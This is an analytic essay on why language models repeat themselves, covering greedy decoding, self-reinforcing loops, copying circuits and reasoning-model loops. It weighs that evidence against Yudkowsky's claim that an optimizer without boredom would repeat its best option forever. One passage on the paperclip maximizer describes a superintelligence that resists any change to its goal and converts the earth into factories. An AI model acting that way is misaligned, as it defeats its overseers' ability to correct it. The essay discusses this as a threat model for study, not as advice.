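# Repetition in optimized language models and the idea of an optimizer without boredom

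## The claim about boredom and how language models produce text

Language models are computer programs that write by predicting the next small piece of text, over and over, and they tend to repeat themselves. A model that always picks the most likely next word will often end up producing the same sentence again and again until somebody stops it. A milder form of repetition tends to appear after developers train a model further by rewarding the answers they prefer. For example, a model asked for ten stories may give them all similar heroes and endings.

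In January 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence and founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a powerful optimizer without a human kind of boredom would find the best thing it could do and then do it over and over, more or less forever. An optimizer is any system that searches among possible actions or outputs for the ones that score highest by some measure. Yudkowsky was writing about the far future, before modern chatbots existed, but his claim sounds rather like a description of a chatbot stuck in a loop. Whether such a chatbot is a small, early example of what he had in mind depends on exactly what he claimed and on what a language model is doing when it repeats itself.

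### Boredom as an end in itself

Yudkowsky's argument rests on an old distinction between what people value as a means (instrumental values) and what they value as an end (terminal values). For example, someone may value money instrumentally, because it lets them travel, and value travel terminally, for its own sake.

Boredom, in Yudkowsky's sense, means valuing a steady supply of new things to learn for its own sake. Natural selection presumably favored animals that got bored, because an animal that tires of its usual feeding ground and wanders off sometimes finds a better one. But animals inherited the urge without the reasoning behind it, so people look for new things even when they have no further use for what they will find, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. Yudkowsky put boredom on a short list of human qualities with sympathy and consciousness, and held that losing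 any one of them would remove most of the value of the future.

In *Value is Fragile*, an essay of the same month, Yudkowsky imagined a mind with all of human morality except the dislike of repetition. Such a mind would go on until the end of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". He also described a mind that keeps the feeling of discovery but doesn't require the discoveries to be real, and a mind that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them. In each case, one missing piece spoils the rest. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not reach somebody who is 90 percent similar to your friend.

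In an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", Joe Carlsmith reports that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, would accept a universe that repeats the best thing indefinitely, though he admits that his social circles are unusual. These people reject Yudkowsky's judgment that such a universe would be a terrible waste, but they can still accept his prediction that an optimizer of this kind would repeat itself. Language models could at most provide evidence about the prediction.

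### The paperclip maximizer

The forecast also covers minds with nothing human about them. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which Nick Bostrom (2003) described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to illustrate that great intelligence need not come with humanlike motives. The maximizer is a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. It would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

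Yudkowsky used the same image on a mailing list some months before Bostrom's paper appeared, and he has since explained that he meant something slightly different. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, many readers pictured an AI that carries out a foolish order too well. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI whose makers gave it some other goal but whose internal processes settled on an arbitrary one. The difference matters little for the question of boredom, since the agent values only paperclips on either reading.

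Such an agent is an expected-utility maximizer, which means it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value by its own measure. It values a plan with an even chance of yielding 1,000 paperclips or none as much as a certain 500, so it prefers that plan to a certain 400.

In Yudkowsky's sketch, a paperclip maximizer would use some of its resources to search for better ways to harvest matter and make paperclips, and the rest to do the harvesting and making. Early on, it would devote much of its resources to preparation and might make no paperclips for a long time. As further thinking brought smaller improvements, it would think less and manufacture more. It would always use the most efficient method it had found so far, repeating it until it found a better one.

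In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky predicted that the vast majority of possible expected-utility maximizers would explore only as much as exploring helped them achieve their goals, and would spend most of their time on the best alternative they had found. The obvious objection is that any rational agent has to explore as well as exploit, and so must sometimes get bored. Yudkowsky's answer was that human boredom is only one way to make an agent explore, and probably not an efficient one. Some readers replied that an agent which explores for good reasons has boredom in every sense that matters, and the dispute remains unresolved.

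### The level at which something is new

A dislike of doing the same thing twice would be absurd if taken literally, since nobody should tire of breathing or reasoning. A physicist who got bored of changing her beliefs in light of evidence, and for variety began believing whatever she read on an anonymous message board, would not have a richer life.

Yudkowsky therefore asked for novelty only at a middle level, where he wanted a steady trickle of new games, projects, conversations and works of art. Breathing and cell division are below this level. They offer so few possibilities that repetition is unavoidable, and everything more interesting depends on them. Learning from evidence and caring about other minds are above it, since a person can do either for a lifetime and still have an immense range of particular things to learn and people to care about. He offered this as an account of how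 boredom ought to work in the long run. He supposed that the circuitry in human brains uses cruder signals, such as surprise and effort.

One of his illustrations is a conscious chess program. Every game looks different to it, with new opponents and positions, and it is content. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and it sees the same position evaluator and sorting routine run on every move. The games are as varied as before, so whether the program's life is repetitive depends on the level at which one describes it.

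Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever, by contrast, is repetitive, even if the pixels change color slightly on each round. Roughly, an activity is new if it offers something to learn that earlier insights do not already cover. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would find a new shade of pixel novel enough, and whose civilization would therefore seem to human visitors to do one thing endlessly. Aliens with a stricter standard than ours might look at one day of one human life and see no reason to look at the rest.

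Some readers objected that there are people who play the same racing game thousands of times and love it. Others answered that a devoted player notices fine differences that a newcomer misses. Neither side seems able to win this argument, because each can define what counts as new to suit itself. Anyone who claims that a language model has become repetitive faces the same problem, and has to choose the level of detail at which to compare its outputs before measuring repetition.

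### The restatement of 2025

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a short answer in the supplement, responds to an objection they say they often hear, that an AI trying to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible would eventually get bored. They reply that by default it would not. The AI would have its own weird mix of motivations, and if it had something like boredom, it would be bored by different things than humans are. They add that the AI would not be mistaken about how to have fun, because it was never trying to have fun.

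Yudkowsky and Soares make the fuller argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the same supplement. They begin with a textbook problem in which an agent has a number of levers that deliver rewards and too little time to pull them all. The best strategy is to try some of the levers, estimate how much the rewards vary, and then pull one lever until time runs out. An agent can follow this strategy without finding the repeated pulls tedious.

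They then scale the example up to a superintelligence that wants to consume tasty cheesecake but cannot calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try the candidates. With a billion galaxies available, it might use up one of them over its first million years trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice. Once the expected gain from another recipe became infinitesimal, it would switch all at once to the tastiest kind it had found and convert the remaining galaxies into that. Its exploration would be thorough by any human standard, yet would use only about a billionth of the available material. The superintelligence would know that a human would find its life dull, but it would not care.

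Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with car doors to explain why an optimizer without boredom wouldn't give itself a taste for novelty, even if novelty is a pleasure. People open car doors to get into cars. It would be strange to want a drug that made opening them delightful, and the drug might do harm if someone began opening and closing the door without ever driving anywhere. An agent that already calculates when new information is worth seeking would see a pill for curiosity the same way.

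They hedge this claim more than the cheesecake example might suggest. They expect a real superintelligence to have wildly complex preferences rather than care about one simple thing. They call cold calculation of the value of information the most likely outcome, but not a guaranteed one. They also allow that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that an AI whose training rewarded random exploration early on might develop its own instincts about exploration. They are more confident that those instincts would not match human ones.

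### How a language model produces text

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer has a goal and looks for actions that serve it. Tracing how a language model produces a very short sentence helps show where anything comparable enters the model.

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which in a real model runs to tens of thousands of entries or more. A toy model might know only four ways to continue "The soup is":

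| Next word | Model's own probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 1 |
| cold | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0 |
| good | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 |
| gone | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0 |

A further procedure uses these probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the toy model produces "The soup is hot" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one sentence in four is "The soup is cold". Either way, the program adds the chosen token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model to get new probabilities, and repeats. Each new set of probabilities therefore depends partly on the model's own earlier output.

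Temperature is a setting that adjusts how random the sampling is. The program raises each probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the program squares each probability before rescaling, which raises the most likely word, "hot", from 0.50 to 0.72. At T = 2 it takes square roots, which brings the probabilities of the four words closer together. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

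The probabilities come from training. Developers train a base model only to predict text. They run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust it at each token to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. When the writing continues with "hot", the toy model's penalty is −log 0.50, or about 0.69. When it continues with "gone", the penalty is about 2.30. Averaged over many texts, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the writing. If people write "cold" a quarter of the time, the best possible base model gives "cold" a probability of a quarter.

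Training a base model is optimization on a huge scale, but its target is a probability distribution that mirrors the variety in human writing. A base model that put all its probability on "hot" as the next word in a sentence about soup would incur an infinite penalty the first time the text said "cold". Greedy decoding happens after training and discards this distribution. It takes the most probable token at each step, which need not lead to the most probable text as a whole.

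Reward training changes the target to a high score. Developers score whole outputs and adjust the model to make higher-scoring outputs more probable. The scores may come from people, from a second model trained to imitate people's judgments, or from an automatic check, such as whether an arithmetic answer is right. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for "good", 0.6 for "hot", 0.3 for "cold" and 0.2 for "gone". With its original probabilities, the toy model averages 0.53. If it always produced "good", it would average 0.9, and any mixture of the four words would average less. So if only the average score counts, it is optimal to give the same answer every time. In practice, developers keep the model from going that far, often by adding a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

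### Three kinds of repetition

The word "repetition" covers at least three things here, and they can come apart.

In a repetition loop, a model keeps producing the same words or sentences within one text. In diversity collapse, a model's separate answers to the same request become more alike. The repetition Yudkowsky describes occurs across the parts of a world, such as galaxies full of the same cheesecake or successive ages filled with the same experience.

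A model could answer every request for a poem with the same excellent sonnet. The sonnet contains no loop, since none of its lines repeat, but the answers have no variety. Greedy decoding has this effect because it always produces the same text for the same request. Conversely, a model might fall into a loop on every request but repeat a different sentence each time. An agent could also make vast numbers of identical paperclips through long and varied engineering work, at least until further research stopped being useful.

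Repetition also occurs at different levels. A loop usually repeats the same tokens, which makes it easy to spot and puts it near the bottom of Yudkowsky's scale. Ten stories with the same plot but different wording are closer to the recolored video game. A reader would be bored by the third story, even though a program that counted repeated words would classify them as varied.

### The argument from analogy

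With these distinctions in place, the tempting inference from chatbots to superintelligence can take the form of an argument with five premises:

1. Repetition loops in language models come from optimization, that is, from always taking the most probable token.
2. Reward training, which is also optimization, reduces the variety of a model's answers.
3. Both effects are instances of a general tendency of maximizers to settle on one best option and repeat it.
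4. Only valuing variety explicitly prevents this.
5. The tendency carries over from text generators to the goals of a superintelligence.

If so, a superintelligence that does not value variety for its own sake would fill the world with copies of whatever it has found best.

This argument is a reconstruction, not one that Yudkowsky and Soares make themselves. Their case starts from what it means to have a goal and to explore in service of it, and it does not depend on whether language models repeat themselves. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* they mention the training of language models mostly in passing. In one footnote, they note that developers use reinforcement learning, a form of reward training, on models that reason at length before answering, but they bring this up to express doubt that such training produces anything like human pleasure and pain.

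The two premises about language models can be tested by experiment. The third matters most, because a fault peculiar to text prediction could produce loops that are not evidence about maximizers in general. The toy model already gives some reason for caution. Greedy decoding maximizes the probability of the next token and reward training maximizes a score, but base model training, the largest optimization of the three, trains the model to produce varied text wherever human writing is varied.

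The fourth premise is close to Yudkowsky's view, but it is challenged by a concession he and Soares make about instincts left over from training. If a model could acquire a taste for exploring by accident, variety might survive without anyone intending it. They reply in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that an AI able to rewrite itself might judge such a drive inefficient and replace it with a calculation of what new information is worth. This is a conjecture about systems that can redesign their own motives, and neither loops nor similar stories are evidence for or against it.

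The nearest thing to a formal argument for the fragility of value that Carlsmith has seen is called extremal Goodhart. Two measures of value may agree well enough over familiar cases but diverge far beyond them, where a powerful optimizer searches, so that the best option by the slightly wrong measure is no better than a random one by the right measure. A goal that leaves out variety might then do little harm in writing emails but a great deal in arranging galaxies. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, since somebody would have to say when and why the measures diverge. He also passes on a remark by the researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples, such as removing boredom altogether, are rather special ways for two sets of values to be slightly different. Extremal Goodhart also does not predict sameness in particular. An outcome can be extreme and bad by human standards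 without being uniform, so even a reader who accepts the argument would need a separate reason to expect every galaxy to be filled with the same thing.

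## Repetition loops inside a single text

Repetition loops come partly from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The same model loops far less when tokens are sampled from its probabilities instead. The argument from analogy starts from the claim that greedy decoding causes the loops, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some models loop in three quarters of their greedy answers and others in one out of 25. Researchers have looked for other causes in the training text and in the mechanisms that models develop during training.

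### The first measurements

Researchers had noticed the problem earlier, but Holtzman, Buys and colleagues drew wide attention to it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages. Each opening was at most 40 tokens long, and each continuation was up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoding method and compared them with human writing. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

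| Source of the text | Passages ending in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Beam search extends several partial texts at once, here 16, and returns the most probable text it finds. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws each token at random from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, here 95 percent. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 12 tokens.

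By this measure, greedy text is far more predictable than human writing. The model gave nearly every token of the greedy text a very high probability, while predicting the next token of human text was about as hard as choosing among a dozen options. In one example, the model was given a news story about unicorns in the Andes to continue. Beam search began a sentence about the researchers and then repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. Plain sampling avoided this but tended to produce nonsense, including a bird called the "umidauda".

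The model and its probabilities were the same in every row but the first, yet the rate of repetition ranged from 0.2 percent to 74 percent. This is the best evidence for the premise that taking the most probable token causes loops. Whether a looping text is also the most probable text as a whole is a separate question. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each time a phrase repeated, the model gave it a higher probability of appearing again, which the decoding rule doesn't explain. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, long or short, including phrases chosen at random.

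### How a loop feeds itself

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this feedback in detail in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained their model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, in which a sentence immediately repeats the one before it only about 0.02 percent of the time. A model trained on this text should hardly ever repeat a sentence. Yet when their model used greedy decoding to continue an article about a crater near the moon's south pole, it soon wrote that the crater was on the southern edge of the northern highlands, and then repeated that sentence until the output ended.

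In their experiment, they pasted a sentence 100 times in a row, fed the result to a model with 750 million parameters, and recorded the probability the model gave to each token in each copy. For example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. Because they created the repetition instead of waiting for loops to occur, they could test sentences the model would never have written.

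They plotted three quantities against the number of copies:

- the average probability of the sentence's tokens;
- the share of tokens that were more probable than in the first copy;
- the share that were more probable than in the first copy and had also become the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

A single earlier copy made more than 90 percent of tokens more probable, even in the random strings. All three curves then rose with further copies and leveled off. They rose faster and higher for real sentences than for random ones. Among the Wikipedia sentences, those that were more probable to begin with leveled off higher.

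These results explain how a loop starts under greedy decoding. The program writes a high-probability sentence, the kind most prone to repetition. A later sentence opens with the same words, which raises the probability of the rest, so the program copies it. The context now contains two copies, which makes a third even more likely. After enough repetitions, the next word of the repeated sentence is the most probable choice at every step, so greedy decoding keeps repeating the sentence.

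A program that always picks the most probable next token, based only on the last 1,000 tokens, must eventually loop if it never stops. The same 1,000 tokens always lead to the same next token, and there are only finitely many sequences of 1,000 tokens, so one must eventually recur and the text after it must repeat. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences has about 4,700 digits, so the text could stay varied for far longer than any model could run. This argument therefore can't explain why GPT-2 loops within 200 tokens. The rising probabilities cause those loops.

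### Getting in and staying in

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. They had one of Meta's openly published Llama models continue Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens. It looped in 26.6 percent of texts under greedy decoding and 5.9 percent under nucleus sampling. They then replaced the first two tokens of each loop with alternatives from the model's top two candidates and let it continue from there. The rates fell to 10.8 percent and 0.7 percent. More than half of the greedy loops therefore depended on two tokens for which the model had plausible alternatives.

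Staying in a loop is a matter of compounding. Let R be the chance that a text enters a loop, ρ the highest chance of remaining in it from one token to the next, and ℓ the number of steps the loop must last before it dominates the text. The chance of a text dominated by a loop is then at most about

R × ρ^ℓ.

A loop has a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 steps if ρ is 0.99, but only about a 0.5 percent chance if ρ is 0.9. With sampling, even a modest chance of leaving at each step is therefore enough to end most loops early. But self-reinforcement pushes ρ toward one as the copies accumulate, so a loop becomes harder to break the longer it lasts.

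Lee and colleagues mainly studied pruning, the deletion of parts of a trained network so that it takes less computation to run. After pruning and some retraining, the model looped in about 63 percent of the texts it generated with greedy decoding. Pruning can increase looping even when standard measures of a model's quality hardly change. The decoding rule stayed the same, so the extra loops must have come from the damage to the network.

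### Repetition in the training text

One explanation for self-reinforcement is that human writing is full of repetition, though seldom of whole sentences. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, scored texts by the share of two-word sequences that duplicate another in the same text. They sorted the texts in each of five collections, including Wikipedia articles, legal texts and medical papers, by this score, then divided each collection into six portions of equal length and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each portion. Models trained on more repetitive portions produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding. The models' output contained more than ten times as much repetition as their training text.

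This correlation could have another cause, since repetitive articles may differ from varied ones in many ways. So Li and colleagues also intervened in the training. Language models of this type use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words when predicting the next one. Li and colleagues blocked attention to a random 60 percent of the repeated word sequences, so the model couldn't rely on them for its predictions. They removed the block before generating any text.

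On Wikipedia articles, the repetition score of the greedy text fell from 47 percent to 10 percent. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen words lowered it only to 38 percent. Human text scored about 4 percent. Results on legal texts and web pages followed the same pattern.

I think this experiment does serious damage to the premise that loops come simply from taking the most probable token.

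Both models used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, and differed only in their training, yet one produced almost five times as much repetition as the other. Greedy decoding can still produce fairly varied text if the model has not learned to rely on copying.

The intervention made the models worse at predicting real text, raising perplexity on Wikipedia from 22 to 28, because human text contains repetition that is useful to learn. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs and found that about half served a grammatical purpose, another quarter were tied to the subject, and the rest were stock expressions such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier mentions of subject words from an ordinary model, its predictions of the later mentions became noticeably less confident. An article about generals' uniforms has to keep mentioning generals, so a model that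 copies from earlier sentences will often be right. On this account, a loop occurs when the model keeps copying after copying has stopped being useful.

Li and colleagues consider their explanation more fundamental than self-reinforcement, which they regard as a by-product of learning from repetitive text. The two accounts are easy to combine, since theirs explains where the tendency to repeat comes from and self-reinforcement describes what it does once a text has begun to repeat.

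They also tested two popular remedies, larger models and instruction tuning. Among Meta's OPT models, repetition dropped sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, but further increases helped less and less, and the 66-billion-parameter model still produced very repetitive text. Training on instructions paired with good responses seemed to help more, cutting a Llama 2 model's repetition score from 48 to 15 percent. But when they built the instruction data from more repetitive Wikipedia text, the score rose to 54 percent, so the benefit apparently came from the low repetition in the examples rather than from the instructions.

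### Copying circuits

The rival explanation is that the network itself causes the loops. The network has many attention heads, each of which draws information from particular earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. In an example from *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a text contains "the cat sat" and later "The cat", and the induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next.

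The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer to do this. Suppose the sequence is A B C A B, which should continue with C. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the earlier head first attaches to each token some information about the token before it, so C carries a record of having followed B. At the second B, the induction head searches for a token with that record and finds C. Induction heads make a model better at its job. In small models, disabling them weakens the ability to pick up a pattern from the text at hand, and they appear quite suddenly during training, at the same time as that ability improves.

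This mechanism works best in a loop, where every token has already appeared many times with the same successor. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a theory that repetition sets in when induction heads dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other heads. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in long outputs. Some heads kept attending to the most recent, repetitive stretch of text, and the variety of the output dropped abruptly and stayed low. This happened sooner and more often in smaller models.

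Induction heads are probably only part of the mechanism. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared them with individual neurons that are active during repetition. The neurons and heads tended to be in the same layers in Gemma-2B, but their locations did not match strongly in two other models. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes a cruder kind of repetition that emerges very early in training, without any dedicated circuit, when attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read scanned documents, concludes that the problem has no single root cause.

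### A comparison of 17 models

If training text alone determined whether a model loops, models of the same size trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested a simplified version of this prediction on 17 published models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*.

Vera Zúñiga gave each of 17 models two random tokens and took the model's most probable next token. She then dropped the older of the two, gave the model the latest pair, and continued. She ran this from 96 random starts per model and counted how many ended with one token repeating endlessly. In each of eight models, a large share of the starts ended on the same repeating token. Such a token is an attractor, a state that a repeated process reaches from many different starts. For the Pythia models, it was the line break.

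Several of the models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Among the small ones, with 125 to 169 million parameters, Pythia got stuck on a self-repeating token from 43 percent of starts, GPT-Neo from 5 percent, and RWKV and Mamba, which use different network designs, from none. Pythia and GPT-Neo have broadly similar designs, so design alone doesn't explain the gap between them. Size doesn't explain it either, because Pythia models kept getting stuck at every size up to a billion parameters, while GPT-Neo models rarely did at any size up to 2.7 billion.

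The larger GPT-Neo models reached the line break even more often than most of the Pythia models, but then moved on. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines where the process goes, but that whether it stays there depends on something about the individual network.

Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that the evidence is weaker than it may sound. The models also differed in their training schedules and tokenization, and any of these differences might be responsible. Among the models trained on the Pile, only the Pythia family got stuck in loops. A comparison of finished models can't refute an experiment like that of Li and colleagues, who changed the training and measured the result.

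Most importantly, the test follows a two-token map rather than generated text. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, the self-repeating endpoints disappeared in four of six models. Putting nine tokens before the random pair could also change the outcome. A two-token window is too short to record how often a sentence has appeared, so the test leaves out the self-reinforcement that sustains ordinary loops. The test gives some reason to doubt that the training text alone determines whether a model loops, but little indication of how often a model will loop in use.

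### Why reasoning models loop

By 2023 loops had become fairly rare in chatbots, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models the problems from two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

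| Model | Parameters | Looping responses under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 45% |

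Within each family, the larger, more capable models looped less under the same decoding rule. This counts against treating loops as an early sign of what powerful optimizers do. Raising the temperature also reduced looping in every model, and at high temperatures looping largely disappeared.

Harder problems also produced more looping, except in the Phi-4 models. Pipis and colleagues compared the hardest and easiest thirds of the problems, ranked by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped on 51 percent of the hard problems and 13 percent of the easy ones. The Phi-4 models often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to present it, which happened more on problems they could solve.

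Developers trained the OpenThinker3 models by distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate text written by a larger one (the teacher), in this case QwQ. A student that had learned QwQ's probabilities perfectly would loop in 4 percent of its responses, but the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 30 percent. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

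Reward training, by contrast, made little difference in the one comparison available. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a small amount of reward training added, and the two models looped about equally often.

One problem asked about 12 letters grouped at random into two-letter words. The smallest OpenThinker3 model began sensibly, then got stuck restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut off its reasoning just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from this student model and its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's. On another problem, they cut off the reasoning after the student had been repeating itself for some time. The teacher's greedy continuations then fell into the same loop, so a long enough run of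 repetition can apparently trap a model that would otherwise have avoided it.

### Two errors in learning

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which errors in learning could produce loops. They call one "risk aversion", though it involves no attitude to risk. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the right next step 70 percent of the time and restates an earlier point 30 percent of the time. Restating is easy to learn because the words are already in the text to copy. But the right step differs from problem to problem, and the student can't tell which of n possible steps to take.

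Write q₀ for the student's probability of restating, q₁ to qₙ for its probabilities of the n steps, and p for how often the teacher restates. The student's average training penalty is

−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ).

This is smallest when q₀ equals p and each step gets (1 − p)/n. With p at 0.3 and five possible steps, restating gets 0.30 and each step gets 0.14. The student gives 70 percent of its probability to moving forward, but splits it five ways, so greedy decoding picks restating as the most likely single option. Restating leaves the problem almost unchanged, so the student restates again. With p at 0.3, three possible steps are enough for this to happen.

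To test the idea, they trained small models from scratch on mazes in which a start point leads to a junction, and five paths run from the junction to dead ends, one of which is the goal. The training examples were walks that moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the right path at the junction is hard for these models to learn, and jumping back is easy. Under greedy decoding, the trained model went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of mazes, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20 percent. With shorter paths, the model learned the right choice and stopped looping.

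The other error can occur even when nothing is hard to learn. In a second set of mazes, the training walks followed a random path, went back to the start if it was the wrong one, and picked again at random. A perfect student would give each path a probability of one fifth. The actual student's probabilities were slightly off, and tended to be off in the same direction each time it came back to the junction. The same path was its top choice on 80 percent of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding turned this small bias into a loop. It went down the most-visited path about 12 times on average and found the goal in only 44 percent of mazes, compared with about 99 percent when decoding included some randomness.

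Pipis and colleagues then made untried paths slightly more likely in the training walks. The new model, still under greedy decoding, never went down the same path twice and solved every maze. Taking the most probable option at each step led it to explore, because that option was always an untried path.

### Why rare repetition is enough

Pipis and colleagues also found self-reinforcement in the reasoning models. A model's probabilities looked fairly normal when a loop began, but as the loop went on, the probability of the most likely next token rose toward one. They reproduced this in the mazes by making one in a thousand training walks go back and forth forever between the start and the junction.

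A short calculation shows why so few examples suffice. Suppose one walk in a thousand always turns back at the junction, and every other walk turns back with probability 0.3 on each visit. An ideal predictor given these rates initially assigns turning back a probability of 0.30. After five turns back in a row, the walk is much more likely than before to be one of the rare ones, and the probability of a sixth is 0.50. After eight, the probability of a ninth is 0.96.

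This may also resolve the puzzle about Wikitext-103. Sentences there almost never repeat, but a model in a loop has to predict what follows text that has already repeated several times. Such text is rare in human writing, and where it does occur, as in the chorus of a song or a page of spam, another copy often comes next. A model deep in a loop could therefore be making a reasonable prediction about a strange text, but greedy decoding produced that text in the first place.

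### Temperature as a stopgap

Most providers of reasoning models recommend a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap because randomness gets a model out of a loop without correcting the probabilities that led it there. In a version of the hard maze whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the student at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal only 72 percent of the time, while a perfect learner would almost always reach it. At high temperatures, OpenThinker3 models stopped looping but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. Raising the temperature worked well where the errors were small, as in the mazes with no hard choice, and the student's walks there were about as long as the teacher's.

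### How common loops are now

How often models loop today depends largely on the decoding settings. Under greedy decoding, loops are common in small and medium-sized open models, at rates from 4 to 76 percent on contest mathematics and about 27 percent for the Llama model continuing Wikipedia articles. With sampling at the usual temperatures, loops are rare in reasoning models, though the Llama model still looped in about one text in 17. Ordinary chat models tend to loop less than reasoning models from the same family. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, the chat version of Phi-4 looped very little, while a small Qwen chat model and a Llama chat model did loop, but less than their reasoning counterparts.

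None of these studies measured the leading commercial models, which are much larger. The trend with size suggests that they loop less, but Pipis and colleagues suspect that for any model, however large, some problems may be hard enough to make it loop.

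## Whether a loop is what the model's probabilities favor

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step of a repetition loop, so in one sense the model's probabilities favor the loop. But the same model can give the endless loop a probability of zero. When researchers searched translation models for the most probable output, they often found that it was empty. The first premise of the argument from analogy treats loops as a product of optimization, so it matters what greedy decoding optimizes and how well.

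### One step at a time

*The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models* explains that a model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and never revises an earlier choice.

In the toy model of soup, "hot" had a probability of 0.50 and "cold" had 0.25. Suppose that after "hot" the model gives five continuations a probability of 0.20 each, while after "cold" it gives a full stop 0.80. Greedy decoding chooses "hot" and produces a text with a probability of 0.50 × 0.20, or 0.10. "The soup is cold." has a higher probability of 0.25 × 0.80, or 0.20, but greedy decoding never finds it because "cold" was less probable than "hot".

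The way a text ends causes a bigger problem. A model's vocabulary includes an end token, and the program stops writing when it selects that token. A hypothetical model might always give "very" a probability of 0.6, the end token 0.1, and three other words 0.1 each, whatever has come before.

| Method | What it produces | Probability of that text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | "very very very" without end | 0 |
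| Search for the most probable complete text | An empty text | 0.10 |
| Sampling | Nine words on average, two thirds of them "very" | Varies |

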